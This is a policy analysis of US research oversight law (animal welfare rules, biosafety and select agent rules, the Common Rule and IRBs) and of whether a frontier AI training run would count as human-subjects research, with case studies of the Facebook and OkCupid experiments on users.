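The Animal Welfare Act covers a laboratory that experiments on live animals if it buys or transports them in commerce or receives federal funds. Nearly every laboratory buys its animals, so few private companies are exempt. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, used private money for its experiments on monkeys and still had to comply.

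The Animal Welfare Act requires each laboratory to register with the Department of Agriculture and appoint a committee of at least three people, including a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution. Under the department's regulations, the committee must approve each project before it begins, considering whether the researchers have looked for alternatives to painful procedures and will use pain relief where they can. The committee also inspects the laboratory every six months, and the department sends its own inspectors. Congress left the design of experiments largely to the researchers. It also excluded birds, rats and mice bred for research from the Act, and rats and mice make up most laboratory mammals.

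Biologists who alter DNA work under a different system, the NIH Guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA. The Guidelines require institutions to have a biosafety committee of at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee must approve riskier experiments before they start, but for some safer ones researchers need only notify the committee. A few experiments also need NIH's approval.

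The NIH Guidelines depend on federal money, but in a different way from the Common Rule. If an institution receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, it must follow the Guidelines in all such research, including company-funded projects. NIH can withdraw funding from institutions that do not comply. A company with no NIH support need not follow the Guidelines unless local law requires it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for laboratories in the city in 1977, so a private biotechnology firm there needs a biosafety committee even if it has never had a grant.

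The Federal Select Agent Program covers every laboratory that works with certain microbes and toxins, whether its funding is public or private. Nobody may possess the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or other listed agents without registering. The government checks the backgrounds of people with access, inspects the laboratory, and must approve some experiments in advance, such as making a listed microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Because the rules are based on a list, a dangerous new microbe may not be covered until officials add it.

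### The 2025 order on biological research

The select agent rules left many pathogen experiments outside federal control, and earlier federal policies on risky pathogen research covered only federally funded work. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which was meant to go further. The order dealt mainly with dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. It suspended federal funding for this work until officials could write a permanent policy.

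Section 5 of the order gave the White House science office 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" research that had no federal funding. If the government lacked the necessary legal powers, officials were to send the President a proposal for legislation by the same date. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that previous policies had not covered this research.

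A month after the order, Advarra's *The Executive Order that Brings Private Bioresearch Under Federal Oversight* (2025) suggested that any private project involving the genetic engineering of pathogens might need review by a biosafety committee, which would be a large change. Advarra sells this kind of review, so it had a commercial reason to take the possibility seriously.

The permanent policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline, and did not have this effect. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project that might produce a dangerous gain of function can receive federal money only after a single government body has reviewed it, normally within 90 days. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would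 require further legislation. The policy leaves privately funded research to a working group, which will "explore" what else to do. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, warns against reading the policy as a ban on private work.

The policy still affects some privately funded research through the institutions that do it. An institution that receives federal money for the life sciences must check all its life sciences research against the new definitions and report potentially dangerous projects each year, even if a company or charity pays for them. The reporting duty does not itself forbid the projects. Laboratories with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, although refusing could count against them if they later apply for a grant or contract.

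The penalties also depend on federal funding. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. The order makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so an institution that lies about complying may also have to pay damages.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad definitions could block work needed to respond to future outbreaks. Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* reported that a Senate committee voted 11 to 2 in July 2025 to approve the Risky Research Review Act, which would put independent review into law. That bill would not settle the question of private research either. The Congressional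 Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists it among the proposals to review or ban federally funded gain-of-function research.

The U.S. Government policy also treats computation differently from laboratory work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism. A federally funded team could therefore train a model to design viruses without breaking the ban. However, the science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

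### Which of these laws could cover a training run?

Suppose a developer in California trains a general-purpose model on web text. It uses its own money, recruits no participants and has no plans for a medical product. The table shows what else would have to be true for each law to apply.

| Law or policy | What triggers it | Who reviews the work | Must the work wait? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
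| FDA rules | A clinical investigation of a regulated product | An IRB, and the FDA for new drugs and riskier devices | Yes; the FDA has 30 days to object | Products with no medical purpose |
| Maryland law | Research on a human subject in the state | An IRB | Yes, unless the study is exempt | Research without human subjects |
| Virginia law | Research on people that federal rules do not cover | The institution's committee | Yes | Publicly available data and many surveys |
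| New York law | An intervention upon a participant's body | The institution's committee, and the commissioner for some groups | Yes in practice, since the committee reviews proposals | Epidemiology and most research on data |
| California law | A medical experiment | No general committee; participants must consent | Until participants consent | Nearly everything outside medicine |
| Animal Welfare Act | Experiments on covered animals, with commerce or federal funding | The laboratory's committee | Yes | Most rats, mice and birds |
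| NIH Guidelines | NIH support for recombinant DNA research at the institution | A biosafety committee, and sometimes NIH | For riskier experiments | Companies without NIH support, unless local law applies |
| Select agent rules | Possession of a listed microbe or toxin | Federal officials | Yes, for registration and some experiments | Agents that are not on the list |
| 2026 pathogen policy | Federal funding for life sciences research | The institution and a federal review body | Yes, for risky projects seeking federal funds | Private laboratories and purely computational work |

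The Animal Welfare Act and the select agent rules are the most useful precedents for this developer's run. Both can apply to a company that has never taken federal money, has no patients and isn't applying to sell a product. Congress could use the same approach for AI by requiring approval before a company starts a computation above a certain size, or before it possesses a model with certain dangerous abilities. This would take a new statute, because the existing ones cover animals and microbes. The trigger would also be harder to define than possession of a monkey or a vial of anthrax, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before the model exists. The size of the planned computation is easier to check in advance, and some AI laws already use it as a threshold.

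A state could act without Congress. Maryland removed the funding condition from its human research law with two short provisions, and that law already applies to any company working in the state. But moving the developer's run from California to Maryland would not be enough to bring it under review. The run would also have to count as research on human subjects, and the only people obviously connected with it are those who wrote the training text.

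## Would a frontier training run count as research on human subjects?

Suppose the Department of Energy, which has adopted the Common Rule, pays a developer to train a frontier model. The award covers the entire run, including data, computation, post-training and testing, and the company agrees to publish what it learns. The project would meet the funding condition, but an IRB would still have little to review, and almost none of it would concern what the finished model could do.

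### Is the run research?

The Code of Federal Regulations defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Since 1991 the definition has expressly included research development, testing and evaluation, as the National Academies' comparison of the texts shows. An activity can qualify as research even if it is part of a programme with another purpose.

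A training run is clearly systematic, but it is less obvious that it is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The company can argue that it is making a product, as a carmaker does when it builds a new engine. Its engineers will learn things along the way, but they set out to produce a file of weights.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) is a panel of outside advisers to the health secretary on the Common Rule. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) addresses a similar argument about collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm. The committee accepted the argument if the algorithm would only ever run on its original dataset. If developers meant the tool for a broader community, or for data not yet collected, the committee compared the work to developing a diagnostic test and wanted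 the same degree of oversight. It adopted this position in October 2022; the July version of the document on the HHS website does not include it.

By that standard a frontier model is research, because its purpose is to handle requests that nobody has written yet. But SACHRP was rather quick to conclude that building a tool that works on new cases produces generalizable knowledge. A company could build a model that answers new questions well and learn nothing of wider interest from building it. SACHRP's advice does not bind any agency, so a department head could reasonably disagree.

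Some boards use a different test. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) quotes guidance from Loyola University's board under which a project is covered if the researchers will publish or present the data and either interact with participants or use identifiable private information. The Common Rule's definition does not mention publication. A board that relied on publication would review a developer's studies only if the developer planned to share the data, although the people in unpublished studies might face the same risks. The developer in this example has promised to publish, so the rest of the analysis assumes that the run is research.

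### Who is a human subject?

A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information in one of two ways. The investigator may get information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then use, study or analyse it. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes, and interaction includes ordinary communication. The investigator may instead obtain, use, study, analyse or generate identifiable private information without contacting the person.

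Information is private if it concerns behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if someone provided it for a specific purpose and reasonably expects it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows, or could readily find out, whose it is.

### Web text and chat logs

The people who wrote the public web pages used in pretraining never interacted with the developer, so they could be subjects only if the text contained identifiable private information about them, and what people post publicly is not private.

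A leaked medical record is harder to classify. The patient gave the information to a doctor and expected it to stay confidential, so it is private even after a thief has put it on an open website. If it includes the patient's name, it is also identifiable. Yet the Common Rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is "publicly available". It does not require the information to have become public lawfully, so on a literal reading the exemption covers the stolen record.

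HHS (1981) exempted most research that used only surveys, observation of public behaviour or existing records, on the grounds that such work normally posed little or no risk to subjects. Officials were thinking of researchers who went through files for a particular study, not companies that copied much of the public web. SACHRP concluded that AI researchers were relying on exemptions that had not been written for their work. In the committee's view, much of this work complied with the rule but did not necessarily protect people well enough.

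The developer might also argue that it wants to learn how English works and has no interest in the individuals who appear in the text. SACHRP considered a close parallel, in which a researcher collects photographs from websites to characterise human faces in general. The committee thought the regulation's drafters never meant investigators to ask whether identifiable private information is really "about" the people in it, and that asking would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. If SACHRP is right, the developer's lack of interest in individuals would not help its case.

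The 2017 revision added the word "generate" to the definition, which raises another difficulty. A model trained entirely on public posts may be able to infer that a particular person is ill, or who is behind an anonymous account. If the developer's researchers use it to infer such things about living people, they generate identifiable private information and those people become subjects. It is unsettled whether the training run itself generates the information before anyone queries the model. SACHRP worried that researchers could study "virtual subjects" of this kind without following the rules. The revision also required agencies to re-examine the meaning of identifiability within a year and at least every four years afterwards. In 2022 the committee called that re-examination overdue.

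Chat logs are more sensitive than web text. The developer might train on conversations with its existing chatbot after removing names and account details. The users wanted help with their problems, and many would expect their conversations to stay private. Under the usual reading of the rule, there are no human subjects if the researchers cannot readily tell who wrote what. But people paste in their CVs and describe their employers, towns and divorces, which can identify them even after their account details are removed.

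If the researchers could still readily identify users, those users would be subjects. The developer could then rely on another exemption, which also covers children's data, provided its researchers recorded the information without identifiers and neither contacted the users nor tried to re-identify them. A developer that trained on the raw conversations would not meet these conditions, but SACHRP expected most such research to count as minimal risk and go through expedited review, very likely with a waiver of consent.

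### Raters and testers

During post-training, the developer pays thousands of people to compare the model's answers. Universities and researchers have disagreed for years about whether such people are research subjects or just workers.

Kaushik and colleagues begin with cases in which the workers clearly are subjects, because the researchers wanted to learn something about them. In one experiment, researchers paid one group of workers 15 cents for each reading-comprehension question they wrote. They paid another group the same rate plus a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled an existing model. They then compared the two groups' questions to see how the incentive affected the workers. In another experiment, workers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and researchers looked for links between the workers' style of deception and their age and gender.

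In ordinary labelling, workers provide information about something other than themselves, such as whether a word is a noun. Kaushik and colleagues argue that these workers belong to the research team. Researchers often label data themselves without being considered research subjects, and the same task should have the same classification whoever does it. If everyone who supplied information to a project were a subject, every laboratory assistant in biomedicine would be one too, which Kaushik and colleagues call absurd.

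The argument is convincing for labeling nouns and verbs, but less so for much of what raters do in post-training. If a rater picks the reply she finds kinder or more persuasive, her choice partly reveals her own taste, which the developer wants as a proxy for other people's. A few thousand such choices on political questions might reveal her politics. Raters could be subjects even if the developer has no interest in them as individuals, just as patients in a blood-pressure study are subjects even though the researcher has no interest in any particular patient.

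Boards also disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Whittier College's guidance suggests that interviews about things, products or policies may not involve human subjects, whereas Loyola's would cover almost any interaction that leads to a publication. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) cites an earlier description of crowdworkers' status as "a gray area that is open to interpretation". McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, favours including crowdworkers as participants because that would bring oversight to their work and might reduce harm. Kaushik and colleagues would rather protect them through employment and workplace-safety law. That approach makes sense for employees, but many crowdworkers are independent contractors, who have few of those protections.

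If a board decided that raters were subjects, much of their work would still be exempt as a benign behavioural intervention, the Common Rule's term for brief, harmless experiments on adults who have agreed in advance. An hour spent comparing recipes would qualify. The exemption does not apply if the investigator has reason to think participants will find the work offensive or embarrassing, which would rule out a month of reading descriptions of child abuse. The board would therefore be most likely to review the distressing work.

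Researchers can also avoid review by dividing a study in two. Kaushik and colleagues describe several teams that collected text from crowdworkers, trained models on it and released the data with anonymous worker numbers. Another team later used such data to train a model that predicted which worker had written a given passage. The first teams had not analysed the workers, and the later team had neither met them nor received their names, so perhaps nobody needed a board's approval. One team doing all of this in a single study would have needed approval. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the definition to investigators who release such information. They also suggest that boards review related studies together, because a team could still split the work internally without releasing anything.

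The people who try to get dangerous answers out of the model are in a similar position. In a project that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, researchers paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies so they could train safer models. The information was mainly about the chatbot, but the team also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language, and someone could use the results to infer which workers were inclined to be offensive, or good at it. If the developer in the example records only which prompts defeated its safeguards, its testers are probably workers, but they become subjects if it studies what kind of person succeeds. They are exposed to the same disturbing material either way, and McKee warns that confidentiality agreements may discourage participants from reporting harm.

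### Experiments on volunteers and users

The developer also wants to know whether the model would help a beginner do something dangerous in a biology laboratory. It recruits 100 volunteers with no training, gives half access to the model, and compares how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. This is conventional research on human subjects, because the researchers control who can use the model and measure how each volunteer performs.

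A one-hour written exercise might qualify as a benign behavioural intervention, although a cautious board could doubt that instruction in dangerous biology is harmless. Several weeks of laboratory work would not qualify, so a board would have to consider accidents, consent and the volunteers' privacy.

The company might want to decide for itself that the written exercise is exempt. The regulation requires a board's involvement only for exemptions that depend on limited review, and it does not specify who decides on the others. Kaushik and colleagues therefore overstate the rule when they say that only an IRB can certify an exemption. OHRP advises institutions not to leave the decision to the investigators, and many institutions require someone in the research office to make it.

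Finally, the developer gives 50,000 users a more flattering version of the chatbot without telling them, and measures whether they come to rely on it. The researchers have changed the users' environment and collected information about their behaviour. If the aim is to learn how flattery affects people in general, the users are subjects, and the exemption for benign interventions does not apply because they did not agree in advance. The board could waive consent only if the risk was minimal and the other conditions for a waiver were met. If the developer only wants to choose between two settings for its product, it can argue that the test is not research, an argument that became familiar after Facebook's experiment on its users' news feeds.

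### The training computation

No living person takes part when the chips adjust the model's weights. Any identifiable private information in the training data would make the Common Rule relevant, but the board would then review the use of that information. It would have no reason to ask whether the model might learn to break into computer systems.

A board also could not delay the run by withholding approval from one of the other studies. The Common Rule has a separate section for awards made before plans for human subjects are definite. The developer could start training and seek approval for the trial with novices months later, when it had a model to test.

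The table shows how each part of the run would probably fare, assuming it meets the funding condition and, unless the table says otherwise, counts as research.

| Part of the run | Are there human subjects? | Is it exempt? | What would a board review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Mostly no; **disputed** for leaked private records | Yes, if the information is publicly available | Nothing |
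| De-identified chat logs | No, if researchers cannot readily identify users; **disputed** if the text is full of personal details | Yes, if researchers record no identifiers and leave users alone | Usually nothing, otherwise privacy |
| Paid raters | **Disputed** | Often, but not for distressing material | Consent and distress, if raters are subjects |
| People testing for dangerous uses | **Disputed**; yes if the developer studies the testers | Unlikely if the material is offensive | Consent and distress, if testers are subjects |
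| Trial with novices | Yes | Perhaps for a short written task | Safety, consent and privacy |
| Live experiment on users | Yes, if it is research; **disputed** for product tests | No, unless users agreed in advance | Effects on users and any waiver of consent |
| Training computation | No, unless the data include identifiable private information | Not applicable | Nothing about the model's abilities |

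### Is releasing a model an experiment on the public?

Someone could object that the real subjects are the public, who encounter the model after its release. Nobody knows exactly what a much more capable model will do once millions of people have it. The developer releases it anyway, watches what happens, and changes it. The public bears the risk without having agreed to it, which is what the founders of the IRB system found intolerable at Tuskegee and Brooklyn. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger made a broader version of this argument in the 1980s, when they described engineering itself as a social experiment.

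Under the Common Rule, most frontier training runs would not count as research on human subjects. An uncertain outcome does not make an activity research. Setting a new drug price or building a highway junction also has uncertain effects, and neither needs a board's approval. Exposure to risk does not make someone a subject either, because the investigator must also obtain information about that person. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would be harmed, but they would not be subjects because the developer would not be collecting information about them.

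The argument is legally stronger if the release is part of a planned comparison, which an ordinary worldwide release is not. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole villages, clinics or other groups to receive an intervention. According to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the committee recommended in 2016 that everyone exposed to the intervention in such a trial should count as a subject, even those about whom researchers collect no data. Suppose a developer released its model in ten randomly chosen cities and compared their crime rates with those of ten others. On SACHRP's view, residents who had never used the model might be subjects.

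Even if the law treated every release as an experiment, the usual protections would not fit it well. Nobody could refuse to take part, because nobody can opt out of living in a society where other people have the model. A board could waive consent only if the risk were minimal, which is the point in dispute with a dangerous model. The objection also concerns release, which comes after training, so it gives little support to review before training unless the developer will use the model internally straight away. It is a better argument for new legislation, because it explains why people outside a study might deserve some of the protection subjects receive.

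### The clause on long-range effects

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), which covers weighing a study's risks against its benefits and the importance of the knowledge, IRBs should disregard the long-range effects of applying the study's findings. The regulation's example is "the possible effects of the research on public policy". The Justice Department's version of the Common Rule includes the same instruction.

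In *Institutional Review of Medical Research* (1983), the law professor Robert Schwartz examined the clause and quoted commentary from *Report and Recommendations* (1978), a report on IRBs by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which also wrote the Belmont Report. The National Academies' comparison shows that the health department's 1979 draft directed boards to ignore all "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The final 1981 version added "long-range" and the example about public policy, and both are still in the rule.

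A dispute over Medicaid shows which harms the clause excludes from review. In the 1970s Georgia ran an experiment that charged poor patients small fees for their care, and in 1976 a federal court held that a board had to review it. A board can weigh the risk that a patient in the experiment might skip a medicine because of the fee. If the results persuaded other states to introduce fees, patients there might skip medicines too, but that would be an effect on public policy, which is outside the board's remit. The health department dealt with the direct risk separately in March 1982, when it published a waiver of its human-subjects rules for projects that tested cost-sharing in Medicaid.

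There are good reasons for this limit. Without it, a board of a few professors and a local volunteer could block a study of policing or abortion because they disliked what legislators might do with the findings. Boards know how to judge a consent form, but they have no special skill in predicting politics or technology.

However, the board still counts the importance of the knowledge, which may benefit everyone, even though it cannot count the harm everyone may suffer when people use that knowledge. SACHRP observed that AI research benefits from this asymmetry because its most important harms affect groups. If a board did review the training run, it could count a future cancer treatment in the developer's favor but would have to ignore a future bioweapon. Stanford later created a separate review for harms to society, partly to get around this limit.

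The clause does not exclude every risk to outsiders. If someone steals the weights during the run, or the model damages somebody's computer system during a test, the harm does not come from applying knowledge gained in the research. But the approval criteria refer to risks to subjects, so they do not clearly require a board to weigh these harms.

### Harm to people outside the study

SACHRP addressed this problem in March 2022 in its advice on what it calls non-subjects, living people whom a study puts at risk although they do not meet the definition of a human subject. For example, a man in a vaccine trial may infect his partner, or a genetic study may reveal a disease that runs in a participant's family. The government had already accepted some responsibility for such people. From 1975 it made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as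 a result of the Tuskegee study.

SACHRP noted that many boards already consider people who are not research subjects and that nothing in the regulations forbids it. It recommended that boards identify and reduce risks to these people when the risks are greater than minimal. It said boards should consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research. Boards should also be able to rely on another committee's review when that committee has more expertise, as a biosafety committee does with engineered viruses.

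The last of the four factors, which SACHRP calls causal proximity, separates the harms it advises boards to consider from those the long-range clause forbids them to consider. The committee gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The study could directly stigmatise their families, so a board should consider how the researchers design it and publish the results. The results might also lead politicians to put such families under surveillance, but SACHRP regarded that as speculative and outside the board's remit. The wording adopted in 1981 supports this distinction, because officials dropped the 1979 draft's exclusion of all effects. Many boards may still read the clause more broadly. In its October advice, SACHRP expected most boards to treat the clause as ruling out protection against profiling and the reinforcement of existing bias.

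In the trial with novices, a volunteer might learn enough to hurt someone. That harm would be less direct than an infection because it would depend on what the volunteer later decided to do. A board that followed SACHRP's advice could still ask the developer to screen volunteers, keep the most dangerous steps out of the exercise, and explain what it planned to publish. If a stranger used the finished model to plan an attack two years later, the harm would follow from a long chain of other people's choices, and SACHRP would exclude it from the board's review.

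A model that broke into an outside company's computers during a test would cause a kind of direct harm that the developer could have foreseen. SACHRP's reasoning would put this harm within a board's remit if the test were part of a study with human subjects. Most tests of a model's abilities have no human participants, so no board would review them. SACHRP acknowledged a similar limit for research on data that do not identify anyone, and left sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors to deal with the resulting harm to groups.

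### Three gaps

Private funding is therefore only one of three obstacles to using IRB review for a frontier training run. The run's computation and most of its data also involve no human subjects, and the criteria for approval direct a board to consider the people in a study rather than what others may do with the results.

Congress could close the first gap by extending the Common Rule to private research, as Maryland has done within its borders. Developers would then need approval for trials with novices and for many experiments on users. The people in those studies would be safer, but the training run would go ahead as before. If Congress also closed the second gap by declaring that large training runs count as covered research, nearly every run would pass, because boards would compare the value of the knowledge with the risks to subjects, and a training run has almost no subjects. Deleting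 the sentence about long-range effects would not help much by itself, since it would change only how boards weigh the studies that already reach them, and reviewing a trial with 100 novices is a poor way to decide whether to train the model they are using.

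## What happened when technology companies experimented on users?

Experiments on users are the closest thing technology companies do to the research that IRBs were set up to review. Facebook ran one on 689,003 people in January 2012. It published the results, so outsiders could work out how the study had got past a university, a journal and a federal rule without any board approving it.

### The Facebook experiment

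Facebook users had more posts from friends than they could read, so an algorithm chose which ones appeared in each user's News Feed. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, described an experiment in which Facebook skewed that selection from 11 to 18 January 2012. They wanted to test whether moods spread between people who have no direct contact, an effect psychologists call emotional contagion. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student at the time.

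A program labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Some randomly selected users then saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time one of these users opened the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. The omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

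Each experimental group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts regardless of their content. The groups needed separate controls because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as much of the feed as hiding a tenth of the negative posts.

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, and the program counted the emotional words in what they wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand. Users who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per ten thousand. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Users also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall if they saw fewer positive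 posts, and 0.3% fewer if they saw fewer negative ones.

These are changes in vocabulary, which may not reflect changes in mood. Someone whose friends seem to be having a bad week might hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The averages also can't show whether a few vulnerable users reacted much more strongly than the rest. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even the smallest effect mattered at Facebook's scale, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and they cited public health as a reason to care. But if the effect was large enough to matter for public health, somebody should have considered the risk beforehand.

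### Why no IRB had to approve it

Facebook paid for the experiment and had no federalwide assurance, so the Common Rule did not bind the company. For a few weeks the funding looked less clear because Cornell's press release named the Army Research Office as a funder. Army money could have brought the study under the Common Rule through the Defense Department. Cornell later corrected the release to say that the study had received no outside money. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study Source* (2014), a list of documents about the study, includes both versions.

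The Common Rule could also have applied through Cornell, which had ticked a box on its assurance promising to follow the rule in all its research on people, whoever funded it. But that promise covered only research in which Cornell was engaged. According to the university's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. Cornell's IRB concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people, and did not review the study.

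The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research, but Cornell stated that its researchers only took part in initial discussions, analysed the results and helped to write the paper. The board's conclusion is still defensible under OHRP's usual test of engagement, because a professor can help to design an experiment without dealing with participants or seeing identifiable data. Kramer, who worked for a company with no review board, changed the feeds and handled the data.

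The editorial policy of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published the paper, required authors to follow the Common Rule. According to Retraction Watch, Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, told a journalist that the authors' revision letter had mentioned Cornell IRB approval for a "pre-existing dataset". The authors had helped to plan the experiment that created the dataset, so it was not pre-existing in the way that old records would be. PNAS later quoted a different statement from the authors, in which they said Cornell's board had found the project outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

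In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper without retracting it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma (2014) wrote that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not stop academics from using Facebook's data. He still worried that the company's methods might not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent".

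The paper claimed that users consented when they accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy. The version in force in January 2012 did not tell users that the company might alter what they saw to study them. It also did not contain the word "research", which Facebook added four months later. Facebook acknowledged that the participants might have included minors, which an IRB would normally have asked about before the study began.

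### OkCupid's false match scores

OkCupid, a dating site, calculated a compatibility score for each pair of users. Pairs with high scores tended to have longer conversations, but the company could not tell whether the algorithm had found compatible people or whether people tried harder after seeing a high score. Christian Rudder, one of the site's founders, wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014) that OkCupid tested this by telling pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%. In a second test, it told well-matched pairs that they were badly matched.

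The false 90% scores led to more first messages and made it more likely that a pair would exchange at least four, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. Pairs were most likely to reach four when their true score and the displayed score were both high, and a false high score had about the same effect as a true high score that the site had concealed. But four messages are weak evidence of compatibility. A commenter on Rudder's post pointed out that people who trusted the site might keep talking to a dull match because they expected the conversation to improve.

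OkCupid had no university partner and published the results on its own blog, so no academic board or journal had a reason to look at the experiment. The company told participants their correct scores afterwards. In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Zwillich and Rudder discussed the complaint that a false low score might have caused a user to miss the right person. Rudder said he understood the misgiving, but that everyone who had sent a message during the test received a correction.

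Another commenter, who had run psychology experiments, accepted OkCupid's tests that hid photographs or profile text but thought the false scores were different because the site was "just lying to people". This is a good distinction, because most company experiments are A/B tests, which show two versions of a page or product to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. Neither version has to contain a false statement, and Facebook's altered feeds did not contain one.

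### The complaint in Maryland

James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, spent the summer of 2014 looking for an authority that would act on the experiments. They wrote to PNAS, OHRP and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and then to the two companies. The FTC announced no action.

On 23 September the law professors asked the attorney general of their own state, Maryland, to seek a court order. Maryland law applies the federal rules to all research on people, whoever pays for it, and MediaPost's *Law Profs Say Facebook, OkCupid's Secret Experiments Violate Maryland Law* reported their claim that Facebook and OkCupid had broken it. The attorney general, Douglas Gansler, said the next day that his office would review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies. A Facebook spokesman told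 the Associated Press that the company did not believe the law applied to its research, as Witte (2014) reported.

The review had no public outcome. Gansler left office in January 2015, and neither he nor his successor brought a case, so no court has decided whether an experiment run from California on users in Maryland counts as research in Maryland.

Critics thought the professors' reading of the law would produce absurd results. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* asked whether a company would need an IRB before it could compare Coke with Pepsi, but the federal rules exempt taste tests and Maryland keeps the federal exemptions. A better example is a shop that randomly changes the wording of its emails to learn what makes people buy. The shop could say it only wants to improve its emails, but Facebook could have said something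 similar about its News Feed, and the statute contains no test an attorney general could use to tell the two apart.

### Grimmelmann's case for review

Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, started from the fact that university researchers running similar studies would typically need informed consent and IRB approval. Participants face the same risks whether the researcher works for a university or a company. Users also cannot protect themselves from an experiment they don't know about, so someone else has to review it for them.

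He worried most about what he called IRB laundering, in which a regulated institution avoids review by passing enough of the work to an unregulated one. He and Henry used the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 as an example. In that study, students played guards and prisoners until the cruelty led the researchers to stop. They argued that, under Cornell's reasoning, Stanford professors could design the same study today and have Facebook run it "independently" a few miles away. This is a powerful objection to the rule, even if Cornell applied it correctly.

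Grimmelmann did not want to stop companies from experimenting. In *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014), he and Henry accepted that a board could waive consent where asking for it would ruin the study, provided the researchers told people afterwards. They wanted each company to have a group that reviewed projects in advance, with experts in ethics, law and security and someone to represent users. They wanted its members to be able to reject a project without retaliation or being overruled by managers.

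Many users seem to have shared the concern. In a 2014 survey by Stuart Schechter and Cristian Bravo-Lillo, 57% of respondents who had heard of the Facebook study said they would not want someone they cared about to be in it. Those respondents had learned about the study during a scandal, which probably affected their answers.

### Meyer's case for testing

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, gave the most developed reply. Her usual example is a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues of the same age were saving. If the executive sends the letter to everyone, hardly anyone would say she needs the employees' consent. If she sends it to a random half and compares the results, people accuse her of experimenting on her staff. Yet the letter is untested in both cases, and only the comparison shows whether it helps.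 Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, used the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of objecting more to the test than to the untested change.

In *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers*, Meyer (2018) argued that Facebook's News Feed experiment was easier to defend than ignoring the feed's possible harm would have been. The News Feed algorithm was already deciding how many cheerful and gloomy posts people saw, and earlier studies disagreed about the effects. Some suggested that friends' good news made people feel worse about their own lives, while others suggested that bad news was what spread. Meyer argued that Facebook had a responsibility to find out which was true, and that the experiment almost certainly kept users within the range of posts they would see over a few months anyway.

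She also thought that applying the Common Rule to companies would backfire. Even if the rule had covered private research, Facebook could have run the same test without IRB approval by calling it quality improvement and publishing nothing, and the public would have learned less. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a company running that many could easily hide a controversial one among them.

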